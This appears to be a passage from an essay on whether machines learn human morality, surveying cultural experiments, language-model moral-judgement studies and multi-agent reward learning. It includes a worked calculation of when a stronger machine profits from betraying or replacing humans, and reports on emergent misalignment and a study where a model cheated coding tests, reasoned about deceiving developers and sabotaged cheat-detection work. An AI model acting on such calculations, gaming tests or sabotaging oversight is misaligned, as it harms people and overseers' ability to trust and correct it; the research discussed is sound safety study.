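Even learners with ordinary social drives acquire different morals in different places. In 2001 Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published results from ultimatum game experiments in 15 small-scale societies. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any amount and the first would offer as little as possible.

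The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average and almost never refused an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews and share out the catch, offered 58 per cent. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more and depended more on cooperation beyond the family. Individual differences such as age and wealth explained little.

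In every society, people at least sometimes behaved as if they cared about more than money, which supports the idea that humans share a small moral core. But this core doesn't determine what a fair share is, so a machine that learned fairness from people would have to learn a particular group's version.

Culture can also turn people against the generous. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported an experiment in which students in 16 cities could contribute to a shared fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Students in Boston and Copenhagen mostly punished people who had contributed little, while students in Athens and Muscat often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves.

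There are far worse examples in history. The Haida and Tlingit of the Pacific Northwest built ocean-going canoes and also captured and inherited slaves. Roman engineers built aqueducts while slaves worked the empire's mines, and Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. The slave owners had parents, playmates and presumably a normal capacity for sympathy. Their cultures passed on beliefs about whom to exclude from that sympathy as effectively as they passed on canoe designs.

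The same kind of learning later helped spread the belief that slavery was wrong, so it can also correct a culture's norms. But persuasion wasn't always enough to end slavery, and in Haiti enslaved people had to win a war.

### When cooperation stops paying

A defender of step 5 can reply that even minds without sympathy have reasons to behave well. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament in which computer programs played a repeated game of cooperation and cheating. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied whatever its opponent had just done. Plants can enforce cooperation too. Soybeans depend on bacteria in their roots for nitrogen, and in 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues prevented some of the bacteria from supplying it. The plants apparently cut the oxygen to those bacteria, which multiplied about half as much as the others.

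In the earlier example of two machines, a machine gets 3 from a meeting where both cooperate, 1 where both cheat, and 5 where it cheats a partner that cooperates. A cheated partner never cooperates again. If *c* is the chance of another meeting after each one, always cooperating brings 3/(1 − *c*) on average, and always cheating brings 5 + *c*/(1 − *c*). Always cooperating brings more whenever *c* is above one half.

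Now suppose one machine is stronger, and that its first betrayal has a probability *q* of leaving the partner permanently unable to retaliate. If it succeeds, the machine gains 5 at every later meeting, and if it fails, it gains 1. With a 90 per cent chance of another meeting each time, it can expect nine more, so betrayal brings

5 + 9 × [5*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 14 + 36*q*

Cooperation still brings 30, so betrayal has the higher expected value once *q* is above about 0.44. The machine expects 28.4 from betrayal at 0.40, so it cooperates, but it expects 32 at 0.50, so it attacks. Its goals are the same in both cases, and its earlier behaviour may have given no warning. Bostrom describes this danger in a machine that cooperates only because doing so helps it calculate pi. He writes that if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

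Copying can weaken retaliation even without greater strength. Suppose the machine sends a new copy of itself after each betrayal, and the partner recognises the copy with probability *d*. If the partner doesn't recognise it, the partner cooperates and the copy cheats again. The machine's expected total is then

(5 + 9*d*)/(0.1 + 0.9*d*)

This is more than 30 whenever *d* is below one in nine. The partner could protect itself by holding every copy responsible for what any of them did, so a single betrayal would have severe consequences for all of them.

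But the machine could also replace its human partner with copies of itself. If it could gain 3 per meeting by working with a copy, it could cheat the human once for 5, work with copies from then on, and expect 32 in total. Even the threat of never being forgiven would then not deter it.

Bostrom points out that an agent that still needed others could miss out on good deals if nobody trusted it, so it might make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others check that it had done so. Its promises could then hold even after the balance of power changed. This would depend on people being able to inspect a machine's goals reliably, and doing so before the machine became strong enough not to need their trust.

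### Human responses without human ancestors

A different reply is that a machine could pick up human responses from human writing, without having ancestors that needed to raise helpless infants. A language model learns from many descriptions of people returning kindness, feeling guilty or refusing to join in cruelty. In Yudkowsky's terms, the text records which levers people pulled and what happened next. To predict the text well, a network has to develop its own machinery linking the levers to the results, and that machinery might also guide how the model responds to people.

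This is the strongest answer to the Detached Lever Fallacy, but it applies only to systems that learn from people. The studies of psychopaths also suggest that predicting a response isn't the same as having it. The record these systems learn from includes defences of slavery and the plans of murderers, and a model that predicts it well can imitate cruel people as well as kind ones. Whether it tends to act like the cruel ones or the kind ones may depend on what its developers reward after pretraining, and experiments on language models have begun to test how reliably developers can control this.

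## What trained AI systems show about moral learning

Researchers can test a machine's moral judgement by asking it whether an act is wrong, and its moral conduct by seeing what it does when it would gain from doing wrong. The studies of psychopaths suggest that a learner can do well on the first test and badly on the second. For systems that learned from human text, researchers have mostly tested judgement. Game-playing agents that learned only from reward have no language for answering moral questions, so the evidence about them covers only their conduct.

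### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to teach a machine moral judgement. Delphi started as a pretrained language model and then learned to predict how paid online workers would judge everyday situations. Its training data, described in the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), contained 1.7 million of these workers' judgements.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched crowd workers on 92.8 per cent of judgements it hadn't seen before, while GPT-4 matched them on 79.5 per cent. The comparison favours Delphi because its test questions came from the same collection as its training examples. Adding some examples to the prompt raised the score of GPT-3, an older model, from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent.

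Delphi had learned to vary its answers with context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But it gave wrong answers to some questions that people find easy, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, reported that visitors to the public website soon coaxed racist and pro-genocidal answers out of it. Delphi also answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, though spending $15 billion was wasteful.

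The workers were mostly educated white Americans, and Delphi's judgements reflect this. It labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on about 8,000 statements that some group of people has a basic right. Its answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of all the statements and 6 per cent of those about groups such as the poor or the homeless. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall figure to 0.2 per cent, so some of the answers that looked prejudiced may have described how the world treats these groups.

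*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's outputs included the judgements that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who doubt that people distinguish coherently between morals and conventions. But Turiel found that young children do make this distinction, and a high score on Delphi's test doesn't show whether a machine makes it too.

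Delphi did nothing except answer questions. Its judgements affected conduct only because other researchers later used it to steer a game-playing agent away from harmful actions.

### Language models as moral judges

General-purpose language models now agree with people about many moral questions without special training. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. But a high correlation can hide large differences, because a model that gave every act half the human score would have a correlation of 1.

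The scenarios came from published studies, so a model might also have been responding to familiar wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by rewording 30 of them so that a small change in the text made a large change in the meaning. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good):

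| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | On an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying one's debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | Taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

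GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted with the last change but barely with the other three. Some of the new sentences are very strange, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. The model was also small, and stronger ones may be more sensitive to these changes. Still, its answers show that a model can agree with people about familiar cases without responding to the features that matter to people.

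A model can also make the same moral judgments as people but attribute the behaviour to different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) read about a doctor who knew of fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or told the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models and the people then rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

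The models' average ratings of character correlated with the human averages at between 0.75 and 0.95. But high correlations are easy to get with only four averages to compare, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 with one group even though it gave almost the same rating to a doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

The larger difference was in how people and the models rated the doctor's motives. In the smaller human group, reporting the fraud barely changed ratings of the doctor's wish to help others (−0.01) but raised ratings of hostility towards colleagues (+0.66). All five models rated the doctor's wish to help others higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. The models apparently rate whistleblowers' motives more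 favourably than people do. Wu and Dreher don't know whether this came from the text the models learned from or from later training.

### Reading about good and bad machines

In the tests so far, researchers asked models about other people's acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do themselves, and tested whether the answers depended on what the models had read about AI. Human writing contains many stories and warnings about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict this text might learn that AIs behave this way.

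Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's invented documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

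The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning at odds with what the developers intend. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

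| Text about AI | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and explained why it rejected it. A model trained on almost no text about AI would never have encountered such explanations. This gives some support to Aydin and colleagues' proposal to build a model's values into its pretraining. But Tice and colleagues found that models given the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gained most of the benefit, which suggests that a model doesn't need anything like a long childhood of moral teaching.

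All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

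Choosing between two written answers is closer to actual behavior than rating a stranger's actions is, but a model can pick the right answer and still act badly when it has a task to finish. The researchers didn't give these models such tasks because the models were too weak.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, deliberately tries to shape its models' character. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The listed authors include several Claude models. According to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues), the document is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude.

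Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons. In the rest, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons, because it thinks explanation is more likely than rules to cultivate good values. Goertzel and Pitt likewise wanted a machine's teachers to explain their reasons.

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training text and rank possible responses, rather than simply having Claude read it before each conversation. There is evidence that an earlier model learned much of the wording this way. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values that wasn't in its instructions. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used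 the text in training.

A model that can recite its values does not necessarily act on them. Anthropic itself warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to its constitution. A good test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns from the constitution, and then compare what they do on long tasks where breaking a rule would help.

### Bad lessons that spread

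A model's good conduct can also be fragile. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. In the 6,000 examples, an assistant responded to requests for code with code that had a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics. Yet when asked open-ended questions about other subjects, the new model sometimes recommended harmful acts or said that AI should enslave people. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

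In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So training on flawed code changed the model's answers on other subjects only when the examples implied that the assistant was harming someone without telling them. Similarly, the older children in Piaget's studies judged acts by the intention behind them.

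One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who secretly harm others tend to be bad in other ways too. Becoming that sort of character may be an easy way to fit the new examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied from question to question, and that the network's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would get worse. This fits the idea that the effect depends on what the model had already learned.

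Other kinds of bad example have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adding a pattern associated with honesty to the network's internal activity as it wrote its answers then reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The model also scored higher on a test of honesty than it had before the fine-tuning, so a model can become more honest and still give many harmful answers. The good examples that Tice and colleagues put into pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment either.

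In these experiments people supplied the bad examples, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model could also learn bad conduct from its own rewards. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. One trick made a program quit early with a signal that meant success, so the tests appeared to pass.

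When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on unrelated tests got worse. It began to reason about deceiving its developers and to cooperate with imaginary hackers. When asked to work on a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. The sabotage is evidence about conduct because the model was altering files, not just answering questions about right and wrong.

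Ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer, only partly solved the problem. The model behaved well in conversations like those it had trained on, but often still misbehaved while working on tasks. Testing it only with questions would not have revealed this.

The researchers had more success when they changed the instructions the model saw during training to say that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the class on computer security, the act was the same but no longer implied bad character. Preventing the cheating also worked, though developers would first have to notice it.

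### Conflict and cooperation for reward

Agents that have never read anything can't associate cheating with villains. They learn whatever conduct their environment rewards. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this early on with two simple games, each played by two learning agents.

In the first game, Gathering, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects, and the apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at the other agent. Two hits remove the other agent for a while, which earns no points but leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful, but shot much more often where apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

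In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. Each wolf near the prey when it is caught earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture made the wolves hunt together more. Some looked for their partner before setting out, and others found the prey and waited for their partner. Across the two games, agents earned rewards only for collecting apples or capturing prey, not for being peaceful or loyal.

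Leibo and colleagues also changed the size of the agents' networks. In Gathering, agents with larger networks were more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, where coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. In both games, larger networks helped agents learn the harder strategy, whether or not it was kinder. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, although the networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units.

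In both of Leibo's games, agents that cared more about later rewards were less cooperative. This is surprising because more recent work tends to find that patience promotes cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that learners come to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they value past experience and take a long view. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically.

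The difference in Gathering probably depends on what happens after an agent acts selfishly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its partner may retaliate, whereas in Gathering, removing a rival lets the agent collect apples without competition. If an agent multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, an apple 50 steps away is worth 0.61 of an apple now. If it multiplies by 0.9, the apple is worth only 0.005, and there is little point in removing a rival. A patient agent is therefore more likely to cooperate with partners who can punish it, but also more likely to remove competitors who can't.

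*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents trained with many kinds of partner learned to work out during a game whom they were playing and to adapt. The researchers then stopped training one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the old one's adaptability to force it to cooperate on unfair terms. But when two agents that had learned to do this trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. They came to treat each other fairly because they were equally able to do harm, much as Hume thought justice depends on roughly equal power.

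Reputation can also help. Suppose helping someone lowers an agent's score by 0.3 and raises the other's by 0.5. Two agents that help each other both gain 0.2, but each would gain 0.5 by accepting help and giving none. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that learned to judge one another's reputations cooperated a great deal at these values. Agents trained by a standard method ended up helping nobody, even when helping lowered their score by only 0.1.

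Reward can also change how a language model treats others. For *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to play bargaining games. All the copies had already been trained on the same human text. Those rewarded for the two players' combined score became cooperative. Another method produced agents that cooperated with cooperative partners but avoided being exploited by copies trained with the standard method.

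### Learning altruism by watching

A machine could instead infer people's values from their behaviour and adopt those values as its own. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts with behaviour and estimates the reward that would explain it.

In one experiment, 300 Americans, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen, while another cook (secretly a computer program) had to walk much farther for onions. The player could pass onions across, but this took time and so lowered the player's own score. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14, though sharing varied more within each group than between the two. Players who later took a turn on the harder side and received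 help there shared more afterwards, while those who received no help hardly changed.

The researchers trained a separate agent on each group's games. The agent that learned from Latino players valued sharing more, and it still did in six new kitchens without further training. In a different problem, an agent with a regular income could donate money to a poorer one. The agent that had learned from Latino players donated more often.

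This is a small demonstration of moral learning that carries over from one situation to another. But the researchers specified by hand what the two situations had in common, matching "the other agent has an onion" to "the other agent has the resource". They also didn't ask the human players to do the donation task, so we don't know whether the agents generalised as people would. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns a group's generosity this way could also learn its prejudices.

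### Norms passed between agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tested whether language model agents that cooperate pass the habit on, using a donation game. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one of them decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount, and the roles swap in the next round. After ten rounds, agents would have an average of 7,680 units if everyone always gave everything, but still only 10 each if nobody gave anything. However, an agent that keeps its units while others give will finish ahead of them.

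Donors can see some of the recipient's past behavior. After each game, the better-performing half of the agents survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over the generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while those based on GPT-4o did not. When agents could spend units to punish others, the Claude agents did even better, but those based on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not improve. Results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently because of small differences at the start.

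Cooperation can build up as agents inherit and revise one another's written strategies. But because the rules were the same for every model, the difference between them came from their earlier training. For all of them, that training included human writing about fairness, reputation and punishment, so the experiment shows a norm growing among agents that had already learned about norms.

### From these systems to an experiential AI

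The agents that learned from text differ from those that learned from reward in much more than the source of their knowledge. A language model has billions of weights and was trained on text about nearly every human activity, while Leibo's agents were trained only on a small grid. If one kind of agent treats others better, its size or the breadth of its training could be the reason. Nobody has yet built a broadly capable system without human data, and even R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text.

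Experiments that changed the reward or the surroundings but kept the same type of learner are safer evidence. In these, behavior followed the reward. An experiential AI would also learn from reward, so it would probably cooperate where cooperation was rewarded and stop where it wasn't, unless its designers built concern for others into the reward, as Byrnes recommends. Leibo's results with larger networks give no reason to think that greater ability alone would solve this.

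However, these experiments can't rule out Smith's view that reason turns social instincts into general principles. An agent that can only pick apples and fire a beam can't form a principle, but a much more capable learner might. It's also unclear whether bad lessons would spread in an experiential AI as they do in language models. If the spread depends on how people write about bad characters, a machine that had never read human writing might cheat at one task and behave well at the next. But it might also learn that fooling whoever gives the rewards works almost everywhere.

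A fairer comparison would put several agents like DreamerV3 into one Minecraft world, where they could trade with, help or rob one another. Half would first learn from recordings of people playing together, and the other half would start with random weights. All would then receive the same rewards, and robbing a weaker agent would earn a large one. If the agents without human examples spared those that could never retaliate, or gave up rewards to stop others from robbing them, that would be evidence for step 5.
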